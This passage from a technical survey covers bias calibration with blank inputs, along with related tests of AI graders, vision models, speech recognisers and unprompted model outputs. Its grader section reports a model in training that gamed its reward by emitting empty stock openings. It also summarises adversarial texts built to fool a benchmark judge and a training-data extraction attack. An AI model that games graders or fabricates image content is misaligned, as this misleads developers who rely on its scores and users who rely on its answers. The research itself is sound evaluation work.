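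Label names matter too. With the tweet labels renamed "X" and "Y", English words and domain words gave nearly the same result, so the bias depends on associations between the vocabulary and words like "hate". Meaningful names were still worth keeping, because "hate" and "neutral" gave the best score once domain words had corrected the bias.

Random domain words do not solve the entailment problem. On QNLI, they cut the accuracy of PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 65.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model picks up accidental relations between the random strings and the examples in the prompt.

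### The average over a batch of real inputs

Zhou and colleagues therefore dropped artificial inputs altogether. Their method, batch calibration, runs the model on $M$ real, unlabelled inputs, averages the log-probability of each answer and subtracts this average from the scores:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[ \log p(y \mid x, C) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p(y \mid x_i, C) \right]$$

If a model leans towards "yes" on everything, its average score for "yes" is high, and an input must score above that average to be labelled "yes". The method needs no extra queries, because it averages over inputs the model has to classify anyway. In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues averaged over the whole test set, but around 10 inputs were enough for good results. For inputs that arrive over time, they suggest a running average.

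The table gives accuracy in percent with one example per class in the prompt. MNLI and CB are entailment tasks, and in WiC the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

| Task and model | Uncorrected | Blank strings | Domain words | Batch average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, PaLM 2-S | 93.6 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| QNLI, PaLM 2-S | 81.2 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 82.5 |
| MNLI, PaLM 2-S | 68.5 | 60.1 | 63.5 | 75.1 |
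| CB, PaLM 2-S | 45.7 | 29.6 | 65.7 | 78.2 |
| WiC, PaLM 2-S | 50.7 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| Average of 13 tasks, PaLM 2-S | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 74.4 |
| Average of 13 tasks, PaLM 2-L | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 81.1 |

The choice of baseline hardly matters on SST-2, where each input is a single sentence. Almost all of the batch average's advantage comes from tasks with two or more texts per input, where correcting with either kind of artificial input often did worse than not correcting at all.

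### A bare prompt for multiple-choice answers

The methods so far assume a fixed list of answers. In many multiple-choice tests the options differ for every question, and one way to score them is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each option, which favours common wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is right, but much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which is not among the options. Wording can matter more than meaning, as when GPT-3 gave "it was 3:30 AM" roughly one fiftieth of the probability of "it was 3 AM" as an explanation of why a bar closed.

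Their solution is to ask how much the question raises the probability of each option, compared with a short prompt that only sets up the type of answer:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

For the question about the bar, $x$ is "The bar closed because" and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is just "because". The score is a version of pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two things are associated. The bare prompt serves as the blank input, but it is a natural fragment of text and works with any set of options.

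Without examples in the prompt, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. It also beat the published figures for contextual calibration by 0.8 to 6.5 points on four of five shared datasets, but fell 4.4 points short on the fifth, SST-2.

The method lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. Holtzman and colleagues found that the correct answers there are often stock phrases, which are likely even without the question. In this variant of the unbalanced data problem, common phrases were correct more often, so dividing by their baseline probability discarded useful evidence.

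### Training a model to be even-handed

All these corrections adjust the output and leave the model alone. He, Long and Roy (2024), in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, changed the model instead. They had GPT-4 write texts without meaning, such as "A message without purpose.", and kept the 800 that fitted most naturally into the prompt. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small model that fills in missing words, to spread its answers evenly on these null inputs. For $K$ possible answers, the training loss is built from the divergence

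$$D = \sum_{y} \frac{1}{K} \log \frac{1/K}{p(y \mid \varnothing)}$$

which is zero when all answers are equally probable. GPT-3's split of 61.8% and 38.2% on "N/A" would give about 0.03. The loss applies this both to individual null inputs and to the average over a group of them.

They updated only the constants that each layer adds to its output, about 0.1% of the model's parameters. They also stopped early, since too much of this training may make the model spread its probability evenly across the answers regardless of the input. When they had no labelled data to choose a stopping point, they used a single batch of 32 null inputs.

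Without labelled examples, RoBERTa averaged 44.3 across eight datasets with no correction, 51.1 with an output correction and 54.0 after null-input training. Null-input training had a larger advantage over the output correction when the model was then fine-tuned on 16 labelled examples per class. The averages were then 77.1 with no correction, 74.8 with the output correction and 79.3 with null-input training before fine-tuning.

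This method still assumes that the null inputs favour no answer, and any error in that assumption becomes part of the weights. Training this way also makes later probing with similar inputs uninformative, because the model will appear unbiased on blank inputs even if it still shows preferences on real text.

### Requirements and recent results

| Method | What it needs | Extra computation | Access |
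|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | No data | 3 queries per prompt | Probabilities |
| Domain-context calibration | About 50 unlabelled texts | 20 queries per prompt | Probabilities |
| Batch calibration | About 10 real inputs | None | Probabilities |
| Scoring against a bare prompt | A short phrase for the task | 1 query per answer option | Probabilities of whole answers |
| Null-input fine-tuning | Generated null texts | A short training run | Weights |

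When the examples in the prompt change with every question, as they do in systems that look up similar cases, a per-prompt baseline has to be measured again each time. Tan and colleagues point out that this can require a prohibitive amount of computation, while a shared baseline misses differences between prompts.

The results on GPT-J, GPT-3, PaLM 2 and RoBERTa still show how the methods fail, but these models are too old to show how large the gains would be today. More recent comparisons use open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

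In the 2025 tests on Llama 3.1 8B where contextual calibration failed because of long labels, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also tried domain words and the batch average. They then tested a version of each that first adjusts for label length by taking the $n$-th root of an $n$-token label's probability. The scores are macro-F1.

| Baseline | AG News | Average of 8 datasets | Average with length adjustment |
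|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 54.2 | 54.7 |
| Blank strings | 84.0 | 15.4 | 63.5 |
| Domain words | 80.6 | 17.7 | 65.6 |
| Batch average | 86.9 | 22.2 | 65.9 |

On AG News, where labels are short, the batch average was again the best choice. Across all eight datasets, every baseline failed without the length adjustment. A long label has a tiny probability on a blank input, and dividing by a tiny number inflates its score. In an illustrative sentiment task with the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* added as a sixth label, contextual calibration gave that label 99% for a glowing product review. With the adjustment, the three baselines were within 2.4 points of each other, so handling length mattered much more than the choice of baseline.

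Gundem and colleagues tested three models on nine datasets with short labels. Batch calibration was the strongest of the older methods, but their own method, which learns from the labelled examples in the prompt, beat it by 7.1 points on average and beat the uncorrected models by 11.1. This implies that batch calibration improved on the uncorrected models by about 4 points, half the gain Zhou and colleagues had measured on PaLM 2-S. The new method is slower, taking at least 23 seconds for 256 inputs compared with about 10 for the simpler methods.

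These corrections all adjust the scores of a fixed set of answers. Guo and Yuan applied one during generation in diffusion language models, and it repaired only 4 of 96 conditions.

### Option order in multiple-choice tests

Most multiple-choice tests now label the options A, B, C and D and record which letter the model chooses. This avoids the problem of competing wordings, but a model may prefer a certain letter or position. Blank questions seem to measure this preference poorly, since they gave a false reading on the four-answer exams that Bhatt and Ivanova used.

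Swapping the order of the options is a better approach, because it leaves the question unchanged. Suppose a model choosing between two options picks A 80% of the time when the correct answer is in position A, and 40% of the time when it is in position B. The odds for A are then 4 to 1 and 2 to 3. If position and content each multiply the odds by a fixed factor, the preference for position A is the geometric mean of the two odds, $\sqrt{4 \times 2/3} \approx 1.63$, or 62%. The effect of content is $\sqrt{4 / (2/3)} \approx 2.45$, or 71% for the correct answer. Under this assumption, the swap separates the two effects exactly, and the tester doesn't need a blank input or the correct answer.

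A method called PriDe estimates position preference this way, by reordering the options of real questions. Wang and colleagues tested PriDe alongside contextual calibration on their five-point rating task. As the previous section described, contextual calibration with a blank input worsened Qwen3-8B's results, even though it used a separate baseline for each direction of the scale. So a baseline measured in exactly the right format can still be wrong if the blank itself affects the answer.

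### Preference and true proportions

Reordering works because an option's position is unrelated to whether it is correct. Nobody can reorder "positive" and "negative" in this way, so a baseline from real reviews always reflects how many of them are positive.

Take a model with no bias that classifies ten reviews correctly, eight of them positive. It gives Positive a probability of 95% for four of the positive reviews, 70% for the other four and 5% for the two negative ones. The average log-odds are

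$$\frac{4(2.94) + 4(0.85) + 2(-2.94)}{10} \approx 0.93$$

which corresponds to a probability of 72%. Batch calibration would use this as the new threshold and change the four reviews at 70% to Negative, cutting accuracy from 100% to 60%. A neutral blank would read 50% and change nothing.

Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice. Three of their datasets, CB and the paraphrase sets MRPC and QQP, have clearly unequal numbers of each label. Without examples in the prompt, batch calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S by about 4 points on MRPC and QQP and by 18 points on CB, though CB has only 56 test cases. They also tried a version that uses labelled data to decide how strongly to apply the correction. These three datasets gained the most from it of the 13 tested, and CB improved by 8.9 points. They did not test whether the label proportions were responsible,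 but the pattern is consistent with the full correction being too strong for unbalanced data.

If the classes are roughly balanced, the batch average usually gives more accurate answers than a blank input, especially when the task compares two texts. It is less suitable for measuring a model's dispositions, because a high average for Positive could come from a biased model or from a batch of mostly positive reviews, and more unlabelled data would not settle which. A small labelled batch with equal numbers of each class largely removes this ambiguity. Without labels, a blank input gives a reading that does not depend on the make-up of the data, although the choice of blank can bias it.

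## Blank inputs to AI graders, image models and speech recognisers

For some systems, the correct response to a blank input is obvious. A grader should reject an empty answer, an image model should report that the image is missing, and a speech recogniser should write nothing when nobody speaks. Any other response is an error, so the error rate on blank inputs measures the bias directly. Most of the corrections based on blank inputs had to assume that an even split was right, because an input such as "N/A" has no correct label for a film-review classifier to give.

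### Empty answers to AI graders

Developers use language models as judges to rank chatbots and to score answers while training other models. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied the second use. The judge receives a question $q$, a correct reference answer $a^*$ and a response $o$, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference:

$$J(q, a^*, o) \in \{\text{YES}, \text{NO}\}$$

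The model in training gets a reward of 1 when the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, answers YES and 0 when it answers NO. In one run, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted almost entirely of stock phrases that usually introduce a worked solution, but the judge still rewarded them.

The researchers then gave ten existing judges ten responses without content: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six stock openings in four languages. The questions came from five datasets. None of these responses contains an answer, so every YES is a false acceptance. The table shows the false acceptance rates for some of the judges.

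| Judge | Blank space, general questions | Blank space, school arithmetic | Blank space, olympiad mathematics | Average of all ten responses and five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 76.8 | 88.5 | 95.1 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7 | 89.0 | 17.9 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.4 | 35.9 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8 | 14.4 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0 | 14.8 | 56.2 | 12.4 |
| o1 | 0.3 | 17.2 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

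These models are all old now, and the rates may be lower for current ones. But the rates vary within each row, so testing a judge on only one type of question can be misleading. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space on the general questions but did on more than half of the olympiad problems. The choice of blank also matters, as it did for contextual calibration. On MATH, a set of secondary-school problems, GPT-4o accepted a blank space 29.0% of the time and a comma 1.3%.

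Deleting the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference, cut the average false acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. The judge may be solving the problem itself and answering YES because its own solution, rather than the response, matches the reference. This would not explain why the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the overall average rate for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

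Retraining worked better. Zhao, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments NO and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on this data accepted 0.1% of the blank responses on average, and its verdicts matched human verdicts as closely as GPT-4o's did. Most of the improvement probably came from the ordinary examples, since a judge trained on those alone averaged 1.1%, but adding the fragments lowered the worst-case rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

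A low false acceptance rate alone does not show that a judge is good. Of the Qwen2.5 models tested, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest blank responses, but its verdicts on real responses hardly agreed with GPT-4o's.

Judges that compare two answers seem to handle plain blanks much better. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models", programs that return the same text for every request, to AlpacaEval 2.0. There, a version of GPT-4 chooses between the submitted answer and a reference model's answer to each of 805 requests. Constant answers that merely asked for a high rating won less than 1% of the time, perhaps because the judge had a real answer to compare them with.

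The null models did well only when the researchers designed the constant text to interfere with the layout of the judge's prompt. One such handwritten text won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark's adjustment for length, and an automated search raised this to 86.5%. The best verified real model at the time had 57.5%. These results show a serious weakness in the benchmark, but they are not evidence of a bias towards empty answers, because the winning texts were attacks on the judge rather than blank answers.

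### Missing and blank images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sent them without an image or any hint that one was missing. They called a response a "mirage" if it described visual details without expressing doubt. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models they tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When they added instructions that benchmarks commonly include, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

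Other tests have produced much lower rates. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study of about 11,700 responses from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to medical questions with no image attached. The models declined to answer about 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis the other 18%. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so a single figure for how often models invent images would not mean much.

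OpenAI's own results show how much training and prompt format can matter. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, and measured how often models answered deceptively. The GPT-5 system card reports a rate of 87% for the older o3 and 9% for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI had trained the newer model on requests with important content removed, rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete the task.

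The improvement did not carry over fully to later models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) splits the test by how strictly the prompt controls the output:

| Model | Lenient format | Strict format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.1% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 54% | 88.8% |

A strict prompt might ask for only an integer, which leaves no room to mention a missing image. The 88.8% therefore partly measures how GPT-5.2 chooses between following the format and declining to answer. The 54% is better evidence of a tendency to invent answers, and it is still well above the figure for GPT-5.1.

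A black image is a slightly different test, because the model still receives a picture. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, asking each question with the right picture, a wrong one from the same field, a wrong one from another field, and a black one. They reported confident answers to unsuitable pictures as a share of all requests, including the quarter with the right picture, so a model that always answers confidently scores 75%. If we count only the requests with unsuitable pictures, by multiplying the reported scores by 4/3, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 76% of them confidently, Kimi K3 92% and GPT-5.4 97%.

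When also asked whether the picture was related to the question, the models wrongly said yes for 15%, 16% and 24% of the unsuitable pictures, in the same order. So these models could usually recognise an unsuitable picture, but often answered anyway unless asked to check. The figures combine black pictures with wrong ones, so they don't show how the models respond to black pictures alone. Ordinary software can easily catch blank pictures, and Miah and colleagues detected nearly all of them from simple pixel statistics.

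Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five types of missing medical image, 200 times each. It often answered "normal", but diseases together were much more common, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests an explanation. Training data never includes questions with the image missing, so a model may invent an image that is likely given its training data, and people tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy.

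### Transcripts of silence

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper has an encoder that processes the audio and a decoder, itself a language model, that writes the transcript. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) argues that the text patterns the decoder has learned mostly determine the transcript when the audio contains little or no speech. He tested Whisper large-v3 on recordings without speech.

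| Audio | Clips | Transcripts with words | Transcripts with any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (room noise only) | 42 | 61.9% | 100% |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% | 100% |

The last column includes transcripts that consist of a single full stop, which explains how the same model can have very different published error rates. The figure for words on silence comes from only 42 clips, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

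In a larger test, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański et al., 2025) found text in 40.3% of 301,317 transcripts of non-speech audio. The 1,270 outputs that appeared more than once accounted for 67% of these invented transcripts. Very short and very long clips produced more invented text, mostly from the 30 most common phrases. When the researchers cut or extended a sound, its original false transcript often changed to one of these phrases, which suggests that the phrases come more from the decoder than from the sound.

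Zolkepli's examples include "thank you for watching" in English and Malay, and "to be continued" in Russian. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) also lists subtitle-style phrases and markers for applause. Such phrases are typical of video subtitles, where they can appear over closing music or while nobody is speaking. This suggests that Whisper learned from many subtitled videos and came to associate speechless audio with this text. The phrases do not identify particular videos or show how much of the training data came from such videos.

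These errors can also do harm in ordinary recordings. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who transcribed more than 13,000 clips of speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses.

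Adding only non-speech audio to a recogniser's training data can make it omit real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained with such audio. It wrote words on only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it also recovered just 41.1% of the common false phrases when they were actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. He therefore fine-tuned large-v3 on both silent recordings and synthetic speech containing the phrases, so that it would learn when to write them and when to write nothing. The best resulting model wrote words on 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but the average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398.

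### Correct answers with part of the question missing

Vision-language models often get the answer right without the image, which is a problem for benchmarks meant to measure vision. Researchers had found a similar problem in textual entailment, where a model must decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, but it did significantly better on six of ten datasets.

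For a hypothesis $h$ and a label $y$, this means that

$$\mathbb{E}_h\left[\max_y p(y \mid h)\right] > \max_y p(y)$$

The left side is the accuracy of the best possible classifier that sees only the hypothesis, and the right side is the share of the most common label. If the left side is larger, the hypothesis alone helps predict the label. For example, the people who wrote a dataset might have used "nobody" mostly in hypotheses that contradict the premise. The 2018 study identified word choice and grammaticality as likely clues.

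This result shows that a model could score above the majority guess without comparing the two sentences, but not that a particular model trained on both sentences works that way. If a hypothesis-only classifier doesn't beat the majority guess, that is weak evidence that the hypotheses contain no clues to the label, because a better classifier might find some. Researchers can also use a hypothesis-only model to reduce the effect of such clues in training, as *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) does.

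Asadi and colleagues ran the equivalent test for chest X-rays. They fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large radiology benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since this model cannot process images, the benchmark's text must contain enough clues for a model to reach the top score.

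They also tested four leading models on six benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of the questions correctly with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. This ratio overstates the problem somewhat, because random guessing among five options would score 20%, which is already 33% of the model's accuracy with images.

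A common way to find questions that do not need the image is to tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this underestimates how well models can answer without the image. In 23 of the 30 subjects in the MMMU-Pro benchmark, GPT-5.1 did better when they left out the image without saying so than when they asked it to guess. They suggest that acting as if the image were there lets the model use subtler clues, but they did not test this.

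The proposed remedy is to remove every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of MicroVQA. Not all of those questions were flawed, because at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$ of the time. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, which is below chance. All three models got these questions wrong without the image, so they may include many whose text points to a wrong answer. The filtered score is therefore useful for comparing these three models, but not for measuring how well any of them interprets images.

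Benchmark designers can write questions that do need the image. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image reduced the accuracy of six open models to between 1% and 9%. With the image, the same models answered even the easiest type of question correctly 40–69% of the time. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, also includes the reverse control, which removes the question but keeps the image and any answer options. This identifies questions that a model can answer from the options alone.

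It is harder to tell whether a model uses the image when it has one. GPT-5.1's 17.7-point gap on MicroVQA shows that images helped on some questions. On the 43.8% that it can answer without them, its accuracy would be the same whether it examined the image or ignored it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* argues that training does little to stop models from ignoring the image, because a model that predicts answers from the text alone can have almost as low a training loss as one that also uses the image.

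Removing only part of the image also does not show whether a model uses it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) deleted 75% of the image tokens before they reached the language model, and two small models lost only about 3% of their accuracy on yes-or-no questions about which objects were present. They may have ignored the image, but the remaining quarter may also have been enough to recognise the objects. A more direct test would be to replace the image with one that makes a different answer correct. A model that relies on the text will still give the old answer.

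## What models write when prompted with almost nothing

A near-empty prompt such as "Actually," has no correct continuation, so a language model that follows it with a proof or a sermon hasn't made a mistake. This means near-empty prompts can't be used to measure an error rate. Silent recordings can be used that way with a speech recogniser, because any words it transcribes from them are mistakes. The text a language model writes after a near-empty prompt is still evidence about what the model learned from. How the model behaves in use is a separate question, and harder to answer from that text.

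### Sixteen models and 36 prompts

Kwon and Zou published their study of near-empty prompts in February 2026. They wrote six prompts in each of six styles:

| Style | Examples |
|---|---|
| Conversational openers | "You know,", "Anyway," |
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Let's think step by step." |
| Statements of intent | "I want to learn about something." |
| Questions | "Shall we explore something?" |
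| Academic openings | "This paper discusses", "The findings demonstrate" |
| Punctuation | "?", "!" |

Kwon and Zou drew 16,000 texts from each of sixteen open models, 256,000 in all, picking one of the prompts at random each time. Two of the models are from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, two from DeepSeek, five from Meta's Llama and seven from Alibaba's Qwen, and they range from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model received only the bare prompt, without a chat template or system prompt, and wrote until it produced an end token or reached 4,096 tokens. The researchers left out commercial chatbots because providers may add hidden instructions or edit the output.

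The sampling used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Because top-p drops unlikely tokens, rare subjects appear in the results even less often than they would without it.

GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of the two OpenAI models, then assigned every text a category, such as mathematics, and a subcategory, such as topology. Kwon and Zou chose this method after keyword extraction had failed on proofs and code, and labelling about 100 texts by hand had proved slow and unreliable. They dropped the 3.8% of texts that the model could not classify. Among the remaining texts, 123 categories had at least 50 texts each.

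One of the models under study also labelled the texts, which could have biased the results, so Kwon and Zou had Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash relabel 32,768 of them. Any two labellers agreed on 72% to 75% of these texts, and all three agreed on 63%. Many disagreements were between neighbouring fields such as medicine and biology. With this much disagreement, a gap of a percentage point or two between families means little, but the largest differences appear whichever model does the labelling.

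### Subjects by model family

| Family | Distinctive subjects | Mathematics and programming together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Programming (27.1%), mathematics (24.6%) | 51.7% |
| Qwen | Multiple-choice exam questions | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek | Religion (4.6%) | 19.9% |
| Llama | Literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%), philosophy (6.7%) | Less than 19.9% |

All three labellers classified more than half of GPT-OSS's texts as mathematics or programming. DeepSeek's share of religious texts is small, but the share is 2.6% for Qwen, 1.9% for Llama and less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS (fewer than 16 of about 32,000 texts).

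The families also differ within a subject. GPT-OSS's programming texts are mostly about algorithms, while Llama and Qwen favour Python and DeepSeek favours Fortran. In mathematics, GPT-OSS tends towards number theory and the others towards algebra, often at the level of simple arithmetic. Claude 4.5 Opus graded the difficulty of these texts and placed 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming texts in the top two of four tiers, compared with 56.4% for DeepSeek, 35.7% for Qwen and 27.6% for Llama. However, the grading instructions put all competition and interview problems in the highest tier, so GPT-OSS's result partly reflects how many algorithm puzzles it writes. The differences were smaller when Gemini graded the texts.

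Some independent evidence suggests that the subjects GPT-OSS writes about reflect its training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a pre-training dataset focused on science, technology, coding and general knowledge, followed by post-training on coding, mathematics and science problems. It gives no proportions, so outsiders can't check whether 27.1% is close to the share of programming in the data. One of the GPT-OSS texts that Kwon and Zou print reads like a model's working notes on a contest problem, with an attempt at one approach, then an alternative, then a plan for the code. OpenAI trained these models to reason at length before they answer, so this habit probably comes from post-training.

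Kwon and Zou similarly suspect that Alibaba trained Qwen on large numbers of exam questions. They have no such explanation for DeepSeek's religious texts.

A subject's share of the output depends heavily on the prompts, so it does not measure the subject's share of the training data, even if the subject's presence in the output reflects that data. Academic openings produced more medicine and biology, while conversational openers, reasoning phrases and punctuation produced mostly mathematics and programming. The 27.1% is an average over six prompt styles in equal numbers, and a different mix would have given a different figure. Within a style, the exact wording made little difference.

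Leaving out the chat template removes the prompting, but all sixteen models had already been through post-training, and its effects remain in their weights. Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a summary of the study from the company where Kwon works, is therefore only half right when it describes the texts as a glimpse of the model "before alignment and prompting take over". Seeing what post-training contributed would require giving the same prompts to the base versions of these models, which the study did not include. Some methods for finding fine-tuned behaviour make a similar comparison by ranking outputs against a reference model.

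### From subjects to behaviour in use

Ordinary users' text almost always reaches a model inside a chat template. When Kwon and Zou used a template, the models they tested often just asked for clarification, because post-training teaches models to find out what the user wants.

The template also hides differences between models. Kwon and Zou asked each of fourteen models 50 times for a metaphor about time. With the template, nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the answers also included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. Two model families that differ clearly without the template could therefore differ much less, or not at all, in a chat window.

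The subjects a model drifts to also do not indicate what it is good at. Less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's texts concerned law, the lowest share of any family, but Kwon and Zou note that it does not necessarily do worse than the others on legal benchmarks. A legal question supplies the context that a near-empty prompt lacks, so the model can draw on knowledge that rarely appears in its unprompted texts. Kwon and Zou give only one example and did not compare preference with performance across subjects, but the example is enough to rule out using the texts as a substitute for a benchmark, which Together AI does not propose.

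### Repetition loops

Some of the texts end in a loop, with the model writing the same phrase over and over. Kwon and Zou call this degenerate text, which is a property of the output and has nothing to do with whether the input was degenerate. A text counts if it meets three conditions:

- It contains a phrase of at least 10 characters.
- The phrase occurs at least five times in a row.
- The repeated part makes up at least 5% of the text.

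Researchers usually discard looping text. Kwon and Zou removed it before labelling the subjects, but also studied it separately. Loops occurred in 6.8% of all texts, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. DeepSeek's loops began earliest, after about 3,000 characters on average, compared with more than 6,000 for Qwen and GPT-OSS. Loops almost always continued to the 4,096-token limit. These rates apply only to this set-up, because fewer loops would have appeared under a lower limit, and a model that tends to finish its texts early has less chance to start looping.

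The content of the models' loops is more informative than their frequency. GPT-OSS mostly repeats formatting fragments, and the markers that open and close code blocks account for 34% of its loops. Qwen repeats long passages, averaging 250 characters, and 9% of its loops contain Chinese.

Polite phrases such as "feel free to" and "let me know" appear in 27.8% of Qwen's loops and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's, but in 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Qwen often adds emojis to them, but GPT-OSS never does. Chatbots often use these phrases, so finding them here is further evidence that post-training affects what a model writes even without a template.

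One DeepSeek loop consists of a record with two entries, a mathematics question marked as coming from a human and its solution, marked as coming from "gpt". People use this format to share chatbot conversations, often as training data. Kwon and Zou see two possible explanations. DeepSeek may have trained on this conversation and be reciting it, or it may have learned the format and made up the contents. Only a search of DeepSeek's training data could settle which is right, and that data is not public.

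The same uncertainty applies to personal information. Kwon and Zou searched the loops for email addresses and links to social media accounts, and estimated the rate at 0.78% for Llama and 0.35% for Qwen. Most of the links they tried did not work, but one Llama text contained links to a Facebook and an Instagram account that both worked in January 2026. Another text gives the author's Twitter name as "@authorname", which suggests that models have learned what the foot of a web page looks like and usually fill it with invented details. The two working links are probably a real leak, since a model is unlikely to invent a name that exists on both sites. One confirmed case among 80,000 Llama texts is too little evidence to judge how much personal information the models could reveal.

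Repeated input tokens once caused a far larger leak. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used them to recover more than 10,000 training examples from an early ChatGPT model for about $200, at 150 times the normal rate. They informed OpenAI before publishing, and the attack did not work on any other commercial model they tested.

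None of this shows how often these models get stuck in conversation. Kwon and Zou attribute the loops to the missing template and did not measure how often loops occur when a template is present.

### Identifying a model by its texts

Kwon and Zou describe each family's mix of subjects as a "population-level fingerprint". To test how well it identifies a model, they converted every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a simple classifier on 80% of them. Given one of the remaining texts, the classifier named the correct family 80.4% of the time and the correct model 49.6% of the time. Always answering "Qwen" would get the family right about 44% of the time, because seven of the sixteen models are Qwen models. Guessing at random would get the model right about 6% of the time.

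Most of the errors were between close relatives. Kwon and Zou measured how close with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of one model's texts in category $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the other model's share. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity, which is 0.94 for the two sizes of GPT-OSS and 0.93 for two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons before it answers. The exception is DeepSeek, whose two models differ more from each other, so an average such as 4.6% for religion may describe neither of them well.

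In the same study, Kwon and Zou split the prompts at random into two halves with the same mix of styles. The GPT-OSS texts from the two halves had an average divergence of 0.075, which is a similarity of about 0.925, compared with 0.94 between the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter models. Switching to other prompts of the same style therefore changed the subjects slightly more than switching models did. A tester who used the same prompts and settings for both models, and collected enough texts, might still be able to tell them apart.

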